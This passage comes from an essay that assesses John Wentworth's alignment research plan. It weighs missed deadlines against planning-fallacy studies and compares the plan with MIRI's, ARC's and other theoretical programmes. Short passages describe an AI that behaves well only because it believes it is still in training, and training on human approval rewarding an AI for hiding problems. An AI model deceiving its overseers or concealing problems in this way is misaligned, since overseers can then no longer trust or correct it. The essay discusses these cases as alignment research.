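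This evidence has gaps. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, 80,000 Hours cites AI's continuing difficulty with running a business, among other evidence, and gives four reasons why AGI could still be far away.

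Wentworth's two-to-three-year window runs from December 2026 to December 2027, so his forecast is still unresolved. But his guess that the excitement was "very overblown" already looks wrong. Reasoning models led to systems that can do a day's skilled work and prove major theorems, and the major advance he thought AGI would need now looks less necessary.

### A deadline that moves

Wentworth privately estimated that the Plan would take eight years, which puts its end in December 2029. Even on that schedule, it could finish too late if AGI arrives sooner than expected. The table compares that date with each estimate of when AGI will arrive, assuming the work takes exactly eight years.

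| Estimate | AGI arrives | Time left after the Plan is finished |
|---|---|---|
| 2021: median of 10–15 years | Dec 2031 to Dec 2036 | 2 to 7 years |
| 2022: 20–30% chance of about 5 years | About Dec 2027 | None; about 2 years late |
| 2024: about 10 years, if the excitement is overblown | About Dec 2034 | About 5 years |
| 2024: 2–3 years, if it is justified | Dec 2026 to Dec 2027 | None; 2 to 3 years late |
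| 2025: a reader's suggestion of about 5 years | About Dec 2030 | About 1 year |

In December 2022, Wentworth reported that the work was on schedule or slightly ahead. His numbers that month implied at least a 20–30% chance that AGI would arrive before the Plan was finished, even if nothing went wrong.

The work has also fallen behind since then. If the core concepts were complete in December 2026 and the practical work still took the five years Wentworth had allowed, the Plan would finish in December 2031, a year after the reader's date for AGI and at the start of Wentworth's original range. Doing the theory and practical work at the same time could finish the Plan sooner, but his first attempts at practical work produced little he could build on.

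In 2021 Wentworth wrote that he would change course once AGI was 18 to 24 months away, and quickly build something from the best understanding available. He expected the work to take less than a year and added the extra time as a safety margin. If AGI arrives in December 2027, the time to switch was between December 2025 and June 2026. In December 2025, he and Lorell still planned to concentrate on foundations "until very late in the game". The commitment depends on when Wentworth believes AGI is that close, so this plan doesn't break it.

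A more serious problem is that the fallback depended on algorithms he failed to produce in 2022. If he had learned in 2021 that AGI was two years away, he would have spent a few months making his algorithms for finding abstractions more efficient and then applied them to interpretability. Without those more efficient algorithms, a rushed version of the Plan has much less to build on.

### Whether AI can provide the missing speed

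In 2024, Wentworth and Lorell estimated that they needed to become three to four times as productive. They hoped much of the increase would come from practical experiments that quickly showed which ideas worked. Their experiments didn't provide that feedback, but AI has since become a possible way to work faster.

The best evidence that AI could help is Lorell's 2026 proof about stochastic and deterministic latents, which took about a month with language models after the 2025 proof had failed because of a false lemma. The proof checker Lean would have rejected that lemma.

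How much this speeds up the whole programme depends on how much of the researchers' time goes into proofs. If proofs take up a fraction p of the work, and AI makes that part k times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 / [(1 − p) + p/k].

Even with instant proofs (k → ∞), the researchers could work three times as fast only if proofs now take at least two-thirds of their time (p), and four times as fast only if proofs take at least three-quarters. If proofs take a third of their time, they can work at most 1.5 times as fast. Wentworth and Lorell spend most of their time discussing examples and deciding what to try next, so faster proofs alone probably won't be enough.

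AI would also have to help choose definitions and research directions. Wentworth has long doubted that researchers can hand over this work without understanding it themselves. In the 2023 plan, he compared the problem to a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven perpendicular red lines, some in green ink. A better expert wouldn't help, because the client can't see what is wrong with the request. He also worried that training an AI on human approval rewards it for hiding problems, which makes its research harder to check. In 2025 he again named human understanding as the likely bottleneck, because researchers have to distinguish real progress from "slop", work that looks convincing but is worthless.

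Lean solves part of the client's problem. Lorell didn't need to trust the language models, because Lean checked every step. People still had to decide that the theorem was worth proving and confirm that the formal statement meant what they intended. The first valid proof also gave a bound too loose for most uses, and they could not have used Lean to judge whether that mattered.

METR's tests in 2026 support Wentworth's view that judgment is harder to automate. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Wentworth has estimated that 60–80% of philosophy consists of finding precise definitions for intuitive concepts, which is also much of his own research.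 The scoring result is only indirect evidence, because scoring arguments differs from inventing definitions, but it suggests that AI is weaker at the part of the work where he and Lorell most need help.

If AI doubles the speed of both alignment research and AI development, the Plan will take half as long, but AGI will also arrive in half the time, so the faster research will be no advantage. Wentworth and Lorell would need AI to speed up their work more than it speeds up the work of AI companies, whose programming tasks are often easier to check automatically.

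They also need to speed up more with each year they spend working at their existing pace. Suppose again that in 2024 they had 30 to 40 years of work left at that pace and ten years to do it. After two years at the same pace, they would have 28 to 38 years of work left and eight years to do it, so they would now need to work 3.5 to 4.75 times as fast. If AGI is coming around December 2030 instead, they have four years left and would need to work 7 to 9.5 times as fast.

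## How much slippage is normal in research

Plans usually run late, so a missed deadline means little until it is compared with the delays in similar work. In 1979, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named the planning fallacy, people's tendency to believe their own project will go to plan even though they know most similar projects have run late. Wentworth tried to allow for it in 2021 by basing his published odds on the outside view. Whether he allowed enough depends on how large ordinary overruns are.

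### Theses and large projects

For *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross telephoned 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo who were close to finishing an honours thesis. Each student predicted when they would submit it, then gave the dates they would expect if everything went as well as possible and as badly as possible. The course coordinator recorded when each thesis came in.

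| Prediction | Average predicted | Average actual | Students who finished in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything goes well | 27.4 days | 55.5 days | 10.8% |
| Best estimate | 33.9 days | 55.5 days | 29.7% |
| Everything goes badly | 48.6 days | 55.5 days | 48.7% |

The students took about 1.6 times as long as their best estimates, and about half of them missed even their worst-case date. Their predictions were still informative, because students who expected to take longer generally did (the correlation was 0.77).

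Further experiments in the same paper suggest why this happens. Students who thought aloud while predicting mostly imagined how they would do the work and paid little attention to how long earlier work had taken. They tended to blame past delays on temporary outside causes specific to one occasion. When the researchers told students to connect their past experience with the new prediction, the bias disappeared. People who predicted someone else's finishing time overestimated how long the work would take.

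Wentworth's explanation for missing his 2022 deadline partly fits this pattern. He blamed conferences and teaching, which were temporary, but also the slowness of theoretical work, which was likely to continue.

The essay *Planning Fallacy* describes the usual remedy, which is to ask how long similar projects took and ignore whatever seems special about the new one. If the Plan overran as much as the theses did, Wentworth's private estimate of eight years would become about thirteen, and the work would end in early 2035. His median date for AGI was between December 2031 and December 2036, so an ordinary overrun would have left him no time to spare unless AGI arrived near the end of that range.

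Large projects can overrun by more. Buehler and his co-authors list several famous cases:

- British Columbia joined Canada in 1871 on the condition that a railway would reach the west coast by 1881. Workers finished it in 1885.
- In 1957, planners expected the Sydney Opera House to open in early 1963 and cost $7 million. A smaller version opened in 1973 and cost $102 million.
- In 1969, the mayor of Montreal promised a stadium with a retractable roof for the 1976 Olympics. The roof was in place in 1989.

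These projects took between 1.4 and 2.9 times as long as planned. They are famous partly because they went badly, so a typical large project probably does better. Their promoters may also have deliberately given low estimates to win approval. But delays can happen without novelty or politics. The paper also cites a 1970 study in which professional engineers consistently underestimated how long it would take to overhaul power station equipment. *Backward planning* reviews later research that found the same bias in many kinds of personal, academic and paid work.

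### The slippage ratio

A project's slippage ratio is the time it took divided by the time its planner allowed. A project that finishes on time has a ratio of 1.

In December 2021, Wentworth allowed about 6 months for efficient algorithms that extract natural abstractions from a simulation. By December 2026, 60 months had passed. If nobody has delivered the algorithms, then

slippage ratio ≥ 60/6 = 10.

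The ratio will reach 12 if the algorithms arrive in December 2027, and it will rise without limit if they never arrive.

| Result | Time allowed | Time taken | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian railway | 10 years | 14 years | 1.4 |
| Finished theses, on average | 33.9 days | 55.5 days | 1.6 |
| Sydney Opera House | About 6 years | About 16 years | 2.7 |
| Montreal stadium roof | 7 years | 20 years | 2.9 |
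| Core concepts of the Plan | 3 years | More than 5 years | At least 1.7 |
| Extraction algorithms | 6 months | More than 60 months | At least 10 |
| Proof that stochastic latents imply deterministic ones | 1 to 2 years | 7 months | 0.3 to 0.6 |

The result in the last row came early. Harwood and Gillen's estimate of one to two years was more of a guess than a plan, but it shows that forecasts in this field can also be too pessimistic.

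The ratio of actual to predicted time depends on the starting date. Wentworth had already worked on the project for eight months when he made the forecast. Counting from April 2021, he allowed about 14 months in total and 68 have passed, so the ratio is at least about 4.9. Similarly, if a student had already worked on a thesis for 200 days before the phone call, the average delay of 21.6 days would add only 9% to the length of the whole project. The table counts from the date of the prediction in both cases, so its ratios of 1.6 and 10 are measured the same way.

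Student theses are a poor comparison for open-ended theory. An honours thesis has a standard format and a deadline, and many students have written one before. A student whose experiment finds nothing can still write it up and submit it. Deadlines also strongly affect when students finish. In a classroom survey by Buehler and colleagues, students reported finishing about three quarters of their projects on the day they were due.

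Wentworth set his own deadline, and he couldn't meet it by submitting an algorithm that didn't work. He also didn't know whether an algorithm that was both fast and general enough existed, whereas the students were predicting how long it would take to finish something they knew was possible.

### Other theoretical alignment programmes

Research programmes with similar aims make a closer comparison, although few of them have published forecasts that anyone can check.

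The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Nate Soares worked, began new projects in 2017. Its researchers hoped to find a practical way to build an AI that people could align, without using the kind of machine learning that produces today's neural networks. They kept most of the work private. At the end of 2019 they reported "steady progress" but were disappointed with the concrete results.

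A year later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy*, Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that he and MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. He didn't know whether it had failed because of poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the underlying theory. He and his colleagues also thought they were moving too slowly to finish before AGI arrived. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the projects and others looked for new ideas.

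MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* describes the outcome as "less concrete progress than we expected". Neither document compares the work with a completion date, so we can't calculate a slippage ratio. A staff shortage probably doesn't explain the slow progress. At the end of 2017, MIRI planned to hire about ten researchers in two years, and by the end of 2019 it had added eight, with a ninth about to start.

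MIRI's researchers gave up after about three years, the same amount of time Wentworth allowed for his core concepts. He continued after missing that target, but he had published usable definitions and theorems by then. MIRI's researchers also published theoretical work in 2020, including new mathematical models of agents, but they described it as unrepresentative of their research as a whole.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) published odds instead of a date. Its researchers want to use heuristic arguments to explain a network's behaviour step by step from its internal numbers. For example, an AI might behave well only because it believes it is still in training. A good explanation would depend on that belief, so a program could raise an alarm when the belief changed, even if the AI's behaviour still looked normal.

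In 2023, on the Dwarkesh Podcast, ARC's founder Paul Christiano put the chance of achieving all of this at 10–20%. He thought the most likely reason for failure would be that the kind of explanation ARC wanted was incoherent or too hard to find.

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, left with serious doubts about the plan. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), he wrote that ARC had made little progress on a formal language for such explanations and had put the attempt aside. His biggest worry was about facts that a network just learns from its data. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did, and nothing inside the model explains why. But if the method could also accept "this model behaves well when asked" as a basic fact, it would miss the deception it was supposed to find. Matolcsi thought his colleagues were avoiding this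 question because they had no good way to approach it.

ARC's researchers then chose a narrower goal, which they described in ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025). They would try to estimate a network's average output more efficiently than by running it on random inputs. A single artificial neuron shows the idea. Suppose it outputs x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, and x follows a standard normal distribution. Its average output is exactly

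1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399,

which a researcher can calculate without running the neuron at all. An estimate from 10,000 random inputs would typically be wrong by about 0.006. For a whole network, ARC's method calculates the statistics of each layer's outputs from those of the layer before.

Researchers can test this goal clearly by checking whether an estimate beats random sampling for the same amount of computation. ARC's researchers credited the change of goal for most of their progress in 2025, which one of them called the fastest since at least 2022. By mid-2026 they had an algorithm that beat sampling on a simple type of network, on average over random weights.

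Trained networks are harder, because training gives them structure that random ones lack. According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), ARC's researchers didn't yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of how to use such structure. They had also made the alarm for suspicious behaviour a lower priority, because nobody had been able to state precisely how it would work.

When Christiano returned to lead ARC, he gave the organization about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers unnecessary (*Returning to ARC*, 2026). He added that if the approach is going to fail, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months. In a reply to Matolcsi, he wrote that researchers now expect to explain everything a network computes and to treat only facts about its data as given. He called this expectation bolder and easier to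 prove wrong.

The odds given in 2023 and 2026 are similar, but only the 2026 forecast has an explicit deadline. If both programmes fail, Christiano's 10% will get a Brier score of 0.01, far better than the score for Wentworth's "above 50%". ARC's researchers have also not achieved some of what they hoped for, but they said in advance that they would probably fail.

Thane Ruthenis, an independent researcher, has made the forecasts most like Wentworth's. At the end of 2023, Ruthenis was "fairly optimistic" about finding a robust solution to alignment by a rough deadline of 2030, with "intermediate solid results" by the end of 2025. In September 2025, Ruthenis wrote in *Research Agenda* of being "pretty satisfied" with the progress.

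The goal had changed by then. Ruthenis no longer expected to solve the whole alignment problem in time and instead wanted to build a detailed model of the world that people could read like a large computer program. Such a model might contain the knowledge needed to solve alignment or avoid the danger in another way. Ruthenis divided the work into three problems:

1. Learning an abstraction from many examples of the low-level details beneath it. Ruthenis considered the theory well developed.
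2. Recognising a familiar abstraction when it appears in different details, as when a glider moves across the Game of Life. Ruthenis had a conceptual understanding but no formal theory.
3. Sorting raw data into sets that a program can learn abstractions from. Ruthenis had only preliminary ideas.

The theory for the first problem could count as "intermediate solid results", depending on what Ruthenis meant by the phrase, but work on the other two problems was still at an early stage three months before the deadline. Wentworth and Lorell were also working on the first problem, and Ruthenis cited their "very promising progress" as a reason for optimism. Gillen and Harwood found the false lemma in Wentworth and Lorell's August proof the following month.

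Ruthenis's new estimate was three to five years, or less than a decade on a more cautious view. The optimistic range ends in September 2030, close to the original deadline, while a full decade would end in 2035. Ruthenis argued that the outside view was favourable because almost nobody had tried this approach, so there was no long history of failure. But that also leaves no finished projects from which to estimate how long such work takes.

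Smaller projects on abstraction give even less to measure. The research group Dovetail gives no dates for its aims in *Convergence of abstractions*. *Contrapositive Natural Abstraction* lays out a plan to start with a version of the natural abstraction hypothesis that was too general and use counterexamples to narrow it down until it was true. One aim was a theory that works for finite systems, which Soares had found missing from Wentworth's early work. According to a later note at the top of the post, the author's focus has "shifted substantially".

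### Counting projects that never finish

None of these programmes has achieved its original aim, and several have changed it. This makes an average slippage ratio misleading, because we know only the minimum duration of an unfinished project.

The thesis study has the same problem on a smaller scale. Four of the 37 students had still not submitted when the researchers stopped keeping records two semesters later, so the average of 55.5 days covers only the other 33. If two semesters are about 240 days, the average for all 37 students was at least

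(33 × 55.5 + 4 × 240)/37 ≈ 75 days.

If those four students had predicted about 34 days, which was typical, each had a slippage ratio of at least 7 by then. So very long delays occur even in student work, but the published average doesn't show them.

The share of projects that finish on time avoids this problem, because an unfinished project that has passed its deadline is definitely late. In the thesis study, 11 of all 37 students (29.7%) finished on time. Wentworth gave dates for three main research results (the extraction algorithms, the core concepts and a paradigm) and missed all three. If each result independently had a 29.7% chance of arriving on time, he would miss all three about 35% of the time (0.703³). The real figure should be higher, since a delay in one result tends to delay the others. Missing all three deadlines is therefore quite ordinary, although it is unusual to miss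 one by a factor of ten.

Statisticians who study how long patients survive face a similar difficulty, because some patients are still alive when a study ends. The standard solution, the Kaplan–Meier method, uses each unfinished case for as long as someone observed it. Suppose three projects finish with slippage ratios of 1.2, 1.5 and 2, while two others are unfinished at 1.6 and 10. One of the five projects finishes at 1.2, one of the remaining four at 1.5, and one of the two still under observation at 2. The estimated share that take more than twice as long as planned is

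(4/5) × (3/4) × (1/2) = 30%.

Someone who ignored the unfinished projects would put this share at zero.

The method assumes that observation stopped for reasons unrelated to how long the project would have taken. That is reasonable if a study runs out of time, but it fails when researchers abandon a project because it is going slowly, as MIRI's researchers did. It also fails when researchers replace the promised result with a different one. Wentworth stopped working on the maximum-entropy formula that his algorithms were supposed to use and turned to natural latents, so the algorithms he promised in 2021 may never exist in their original form.

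A researcher's own finished work can be misleading for the same reason. In September 2021, Wentworth had three steps left before he could build the algorithms. His recent theoretical steps had taken two or three months each, and at that pace three more would take six to nine months, finishing between March and June 2022. His forecast was consistent with this record, but the record included only steps he had finished, so he couldn't tell from it that the next one, a general proof of the formula, might never work.

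## Deciding what the slippage and redirection mean

The missed deadlines show that Wentworth was too optimistic in 2021, but not why. The reason matters to anyone deciding whether to fund, join or imitate the work.

One explanation is ordinary research uncertainty, meaning that the promised tools are reachable by roughly the route Wentworth planned, but he underestimated how long it would take.

Another possible explanation is that this line of work will never produce an abstraction thermometer, either because the problem is too hard or because no single theory covers the concepts people use.

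The remaining explanation, healthy deconfusion, is that the tools are reachable, but the researchers started with some wrong questions and made progress by replacing them.

Only one of these can be true of the thermometer, but each could be true of some other part of the programme. None of them guarantees that the tools would arrive before AGI.

### What to expect under each explanation

| Evidence | Ordinary uncertainty | Intractability | Healthy deconfusion |
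|---|---|---|---|
| Deadlines | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Theorems | Some | Some, mostly about simple cases | Some, and they change the questions |
| Promised results | Arrive late, much as described | Never arrive | Give way to different results |
| Open questions | The same ones, but fewer | New ones, just as broad | New ones that are narrower |
| New predictions | Some come true, though late | None come true | Some come true once the questions improve |
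| Changes of direction | Rare | Follow failures | Follow discoveries |

Missed deadlines don't show which explanation is right. Theorems are weak evidence too, because a good mathematician can usually prove something about a simple case even if the general problem is hopeless. Abandoned promises fit both intractability and deconfusion, since researchers stop working on a question both when they are stuck and when they have seen why the question was wrong.

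The checks in the last three rows are more useful: whether the questions became narrower, whether the theory has predicted anything new, and why the researchers changed direction.

### Whether the open questions became narrower

A question has become narrower if asking the new version requires knowing part of the answer to the old one. For example, "What law connects the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas?" is narrower than "Which properties of a gas matter?"

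In his September 2021 update to *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth listed the questions he still needed to answer before he could write a program that extracts abstractions. That December, in *The Plan*, he added the question of why trained systems are modular, which he expected to tackle next. The table compares these questions with the open problems in *The Plan − 2025 Update*.

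| Question in 2021 | Position in December 2025 | Narrower? |
|---|---|---|
| Are all conserved quantities, apart from finite ones, infinite averages? | Natural latents work for finite systems, so the theory no longer depends on the answer | No longer needed |
| Do abstractions always give distributions an exponential form? | Nobody proved it, and Wentworth now asks which representations are natural | No |
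| There are many ways to divide a system into layers, each with its own summaries. Can a theory combine them? | Natural latents need only a probability distribution over the parts, with no layers | Mostly answered |
| What efficient algorithm finds the summaries? | Still missing; he also asks how to work out high-level laws and fill in low-level details efficiently | Partly |
| Why are trained systems modular, and how do their modules match the environment? | He asks how networks represent the structure of their environment at all | No |

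The clearest improvement is in the question about high-level laws. With natural latents, a theorist can divide the summary of an electronic circuit into separate wires and transistors by looking for components that are natural over different physical pieces of the circuit, and can then ask what laws connect those variables. In 2021 Wentworth had no definition of the variables that worked for a finite circuit.

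He also asks why so many technical drawings, from circuits to dependency graphs, are string diagrams (boxes joined by lines). A theorem could answer this specific question by showing that every natural high-level description takes this form. But readers of the post disagreed about whether the question is about the world at all. One suggested that people draw such diagrams because they can't keep track of many interacting causes. Nobody draws a diagram to explain why methanol freezes at −98°C instead of −96°C, because it would need a vast number of arrows. Another reader thought that rough rules could at least explain why the figure isn't −108°C. A third argued that string diagrams are the simplest way to show both how information travels through time and which things don't influence each other. If the first reader is right, the diagrams reflect a limit of human minds that an AI might not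 share.

Researchers have made hardly any progress on the question of representation. Information theory measures how much one variable reveals about another, but not how hard it is to work out. For example, a cryptographic function can scramble a message so that it still contains all of the original information, but nobody can recover it in practice. Similarly, the central theorem about natural latents guarantees that one mind's latent is a function of another's, but not that any computer could calculate the function. The three outside reviewers who examined the programme in March 2023 pointed out this gap. Wentworth agreed, and replied that representation had been his main focus for the previous month. Nearly three years later, it is still on his list, described in very general terms.

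The reviewers raised another problem that isn't on the 2025 list. Let X₁ and X₂ be the positions of two particles, following a joint normal distribution with equal variances and a positive correlation. Each position then reveals something about the other. A physicist could equally well describe the particles by their centre C = (X₁ + X₂)/2 and their separation S = X₁ − X₂. But

Cov(C, S) = ½[Var(X₁) − Var(X₂)] = 0,

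and jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent. The shared information has disappeared, although nothing about the particles has changed.

Wentworth replied that the universe has a preferred division into local regions, so a sensible description won't mix variables from distant places. One reviewer was sceptical, because a centre of mass combines the positions of many particles and is still reasonable to use. The 2025 theorem about translating between minds avoids the problem by assuming that both minds divide the world the same way.

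The questions about neural networks became broader. In *The Plan − 2022 Update*, Wentworth thought that grokking, in which a network suddenly learns a general rule long after memorising its training data, was literally a phase change, like water freezing. He thought the main next step was to understand such changes. He warned that the idea might not last more than a few weeks, and he doesn't mention it in the 2025 post. Instead, he points to another piece of work as an example of what an answer might look like, though he says it is probably the wrong approach.

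The theory of physical systems therefore fits deconfusion fairly well, while the study of networks doesn't. The thermometer requires both.

### Whether the theory predicts anything new

Research on narrower questions can still fail if the theory behind them is wrong about the world. Good scientists often keep a theory after its predictions fail, and the philosopher Imre Lakatos offered a way to judge researchers who do this.

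Lakatos assessed whole research programmes instead of single theories, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* explains. A programme has a hard core of claims that its members won't give up and a "protective belt" of extra assumptions that they adjust when something goes wrong. When a planet strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept Newton's laws and looked for another body pulling on it.

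Lakatos called a programme progressive if each new version predicts surprising facts and some of those predictions come true. A fact is surprising if neither rival theories nor common knowledge would lead anyone to expect it. For example, Edmond Halley used Newton's mechanics to calculate when and where a comet would return, and decades later it did. A programme is degenerating if its members predict nothing new or their new predictions keep failing. Lakatos's example was the Marxists, who had predicted that the first socialist revolution would happen in the most industrialised society and devised an explanation after it happened in Russia.

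In Lakatos's terms, the hard core of Wentworth's programme is the natural abstraction hypothesis and the idea that an abstraction is the information that matters far away. The protective belt has included linear approximations, exponential families and natural latents. Wentworth was entitled to replace each of these when it failed, but Lakatos would have asked what new facts the replacements predicted.

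So far there are few candidates. Physicists knew which quantities describe a gas long before the Telephone Theorem. The agreement between Wentworth's two digit generators was unsurprising because they had the same training data. In 2025 he reported that commutative diagrams, in which different routes between two points must give the same result, have surprising approximate solutions when applied to neural networks. One of these is sparse activation, where only a few parts of a network are active at once. Interpretability researchers already knew that sparse patterns were common, so this result at best explains a known fact.

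The image editor came closest to testing a surprising prediction, that controls based on natural latents would match human concepts better than existing controls. It was too crude to show whether the prediction was right. By Lakatos's standard, the programme is not yet progressive as science.

The research does better when judged as mathematics. In an earlier work, *Proofs and Refutations*, Lakatos described how counterexamples improve proofs. Sometimes a counterexample breaks one step of a proof without refuting the conclusion, and the right response is to look for a better step. This happened when Gillen and Harwood refuted the lemma about redrawing latents. The conjecture survived, and Lorell later proved it.

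Lakatos also allowed researchers plenty of time. Copernicus's theory of 1543 implied that nearby stars should appear to shift as the Earth moves around the Sun. Nobody detected the shift until 1838, because it was too small for earlier instruments. Wentworth could similarly argue that he can't test his theory properly until someone builds the instrument. But by 1838 astronomers had long accepted that the Earth orbits the Sun, and Newton's mechanics had passed tests like Halley's. Wentworth's theory has no comparable success yet.

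A fair test would be to calculate the natural latents of some system, predict what a network trained on it will represent, and only then look inside the network. The prediction would have to differ from what people would expect based on existing interpretability methods. Lakatos thought degenerating programmes could recover, and one clear success of this kind would change the verdict.

### Why the researchers changed direction

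A change of direction is a good sign if the researchers can name the discovery that prompted it. If they know only that the last attempt didn't work, they may have no better reason to expect the next one to succeed.

| Change | What prompted it | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 2021: from linear approximations to conserved quantities | Wentworth realised that small regions don't reveal what chaos erases | Forced by a result |
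| 2022: from value learning to finding targets inside the AI | An argument about corrigibility | Forced by an argument |
| 2023: from exponential forms to natural latents | A proof failed, and a more flexible definition was available | Followed a failure, but with a better replacement |
| 2023: from selection theorems to singular learning theory | Other researchers had a more exact theory | Adopted from others |
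| 2024–2025: from applications back to theory | The image editor failed for unclear reasons | Followed a failure |
| 2025: from natural latents to "the next foothold" | Wentworth identified what natural latents leave out | Partly forced by results, with no replacement yet |

Wentworth gave up value learning as the only target without needing an experiment. He had ignored corrigibility because it looked to him like an assortment of desirable behaviours, and because he expected an AI with human values to accept correction anyway. Eliezer Yudkowsky reversed that argument in conversation, arguing that if human values include wanting a correctable AI, then anyone who specifies human values must also solve the mathematics of corrigibility. Wentworth then reread MIRI's old negative results on the subject and found them weak. He decided that researchers would have to discover which targets an AI's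 concepts can express.

This was a reasonable conclusion, but it made the Plan depend even more on the missing tools. The Plan named its target in 2021, but since 2022 choosing the target has required reading the AI's concepts first.

The new approach may also be no easier than the old one. A reader of the 2025 post argued that a mind's values are spread throughout it, so replacing them may be as hard as writing a new mind. The reader imagined editing a person on a desert island so that they spend 50 years on one problem in number theory. In this example, the person eventually wonders why they are doing it. An editor could try to remove the person's ability to ask that question, but the person needs the same ability to decide which smaller problems are worth solving.

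Another reader replied that people can make good plans for goals they don't have, which suggests that planning ability is separate from goals and easy to redirect. The critic agreed that this holds when someone thinks for about ten minutes, but not for decades. After working on the problem for a few hours, the critic became somewhat more optimistic about redirecting a mind towards well-defined research, though not towards human values.

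The move to natural latents began with a failure, but it is what healthy deconfusion should look like. Three months after Wentworth reported his proof of the exponential form for Bayes nets, the outside reviewers wrote that, judging by private communication, the proof seemed not to have worked. The replacement was clearly better, because natural latents work for finite systems, tolerate approximation and, as Wentworth points out in *The Plan − 2023 Version*, don't need a graph of causes.

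The change from selection theorems to singular learning theory was also an improvement. In 2021 Wentworth thought that training and evolution produce the structures they do largely because they find broad optima, which are good solutions surrounded by many others that are nearly as good. Singular learning theory makes "broad" exact. Near a solution, the volume of settings whose error is within ε of the best is roughly proportional to

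ε^λ,

apart from a slowly changing factor, so a smaller λ means a broader optimum.

Suppose a network has two adjustable numbers, a and b, each between −1 and 1. If its error is a² + b², the settings with an error below 0.0001 form a disc with an area of about 0.0003, and λ = 1. If the error is only a², because b makes no difference, they form a strip with an area of 0.04, and λ = ½. The strip is about 127 times as large as the disc, although both networks have two adjustable numbers.

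Wentworth wasn't sure that λ was the right quantity for every purpose, and he hadn't tried it enough to know. The theory uses λ to generalise an older formula, the Bayesian information criterion, which he considered a poor approximation. But the older formula failed mainly for models with many parameters, where the new theory should be strongest.

The reasons for the latest changes are weaker. Wentworth and Lorell learned too little from the image editor for its failure to guide what they did next. In 2025 Wentworth could describe exactly what natural latents leave out, which is useful, but he didn't know how to supply what was missing. If the next change also follows an unexplained failure, the problem will look more likely to be intractable.

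### Whether the missing experiments matter

The outside reviewers were worried that there had been no major empirical tests nearly two years after Wentworth announced a project to test the natural abstraction hypothesis. In April, September and December 2021, he had seemed optimistic about running experiments soon. The reviewers couldn't tell whether the theory had brought such tests any closer, and they thought ordinary interpretability research was already making progress on the same question.

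Wentworth replied that he runs experiments when they will teach him something, not to convince other people. He already had plenty of informal evidence for a rough version of the hypothesis. For the details he was still working out, he couldn't easily tell whether an experiment measured the right thing.

That difficulty is real. In the 2023 version of the Plan, he gives the example of engineers who want to stop a secure device from leaking its internal signals by radio. They might check that the radio output has no correlation with those signals. But let a signal X follow a standard normal distribution and let the device broadcast X². The correlation is zero because

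Cov(X, X²) = E[X³] − E[X]E[X²] = 0,

yet an eavesdropper learns the signal exactly, apart from its sign. The engineers should have required zero mutual information, but they couldn't have measured it before someone had defined it.

Wentworth had met this problem himself some years earlier, when he tried to find a simple probabilistic model inside the equations that describe how *E. coli* swims towards food. He could do the calculation, but the answer was extremely unstable because his definition allowed far too many solutions. He concluded that the obvious definition of an agent leaves out something important, perhaps that the agent's internal variables must correspond to things in its environment. He thinks interpretability researchers make a similar mistake when they assume that single neurons, or directions in a network's activity, are the natural units of its concepts.

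The *E. coli* test is also a reason not to wait, because it was premature and he still learned something from it. He made the same point in 2021 with the example of transistors, where failed attempts to build amplifiers led to the first decent understanding of semiconductors. A long-running programme should therefore produce some informative failures, and the 2021 discovery about chaos was one. The Game of Life attempts and the image editor were not informative, or at least nobody has published what the researchers learned from them.

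The reviewers' complaint is better supported now than when they made it. Wentworth has since tried a practical application, but none of the three experiments he proposed in 2021 has fully succeeded, five years and eight months after he announced the project.

His other defence is that robust bottlenecks keep their value when plans change. In *Plans Are Predictions, Not Optimization Targets*, he notes that the engineer in his 1940 example might have discovered the importance of very pure silicon without needing a plan that foresaw it. In 2023 he added that a subproblem that blocks many known routes is also likely to block whichever unknown route is eventually taken.

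This is a good reason not to count every change of target as wasted work. But a robust bottleneck can still be impossible to remove, so the argument supports the importance of the problem without showing that it is tractable.

The reviewers also doubted that every route has to pass through it. Measure theory gives probability its rigorous foundation, yet people did much useful work on probability without it. Wentworth answered that outsiders shouldn't expect to find his view obvious until they have repeatedly tried the other problems and failed. He may be right, but his answer gives outsiders no way to check.

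### Whether one theory can cover every concept

Two readers of the 2025 post argued most directly that the problem was intractable. One thought that Wentworth and Lorell were making little progress given how close they had said they were. The reader said they were repeating a mistake that Francis Bacon criticised in the seventeenth century, when philosophers jumped from a few examples to the most general principles instead of climbing gradually through intermediate ones. The reader recommended studying particular words in detail, then similar words, and only later looking for a theory of them all.

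The other reader thought there might be no such theory. This reader compared looking for a formula for good concepts to looking for one for a strong economy. Many separate ideas go into an economy, and probably into a mind's system of concepts too. The reader guessed that about 10,000 people in history had added at least as much to our understanding of concepts as Wentworth and Lorell. The reader might have accepted 1,000, but thought 100 very unlikely. If so many contributions of that size have left most of the work undone, one more is unlikely to bring a definitive theory close.

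The first reader disagreed with the count. They ranked Wentworth third among writers on the philosophy of alignment, although they weren't sure his mathematics was useful.

Nobody can check the figure of 10,000, and the comparison with economies is weaker than it seems. A general theory can set limits without listing every case. Thermodynamics, for example, gives the maximum efficiency of any engine running between two temperatures without providing a design for a good one. Natural latents could do the same for concepts, by specifying what information a shared concept must contain while leaving its other features to psychology and linguistics. That would be valuable, but it would fall short of the thermometer, which has to find the concepts and present them in readable form.

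Wentworth would presumably answer Bacon's complaint by saying that he does work from cases. He and Lorell had tested ideas on the Game of Life, the Ising model and equations for reacting chemicals. But these are all simple physical systems, and the reader wanted them to study human concepts.

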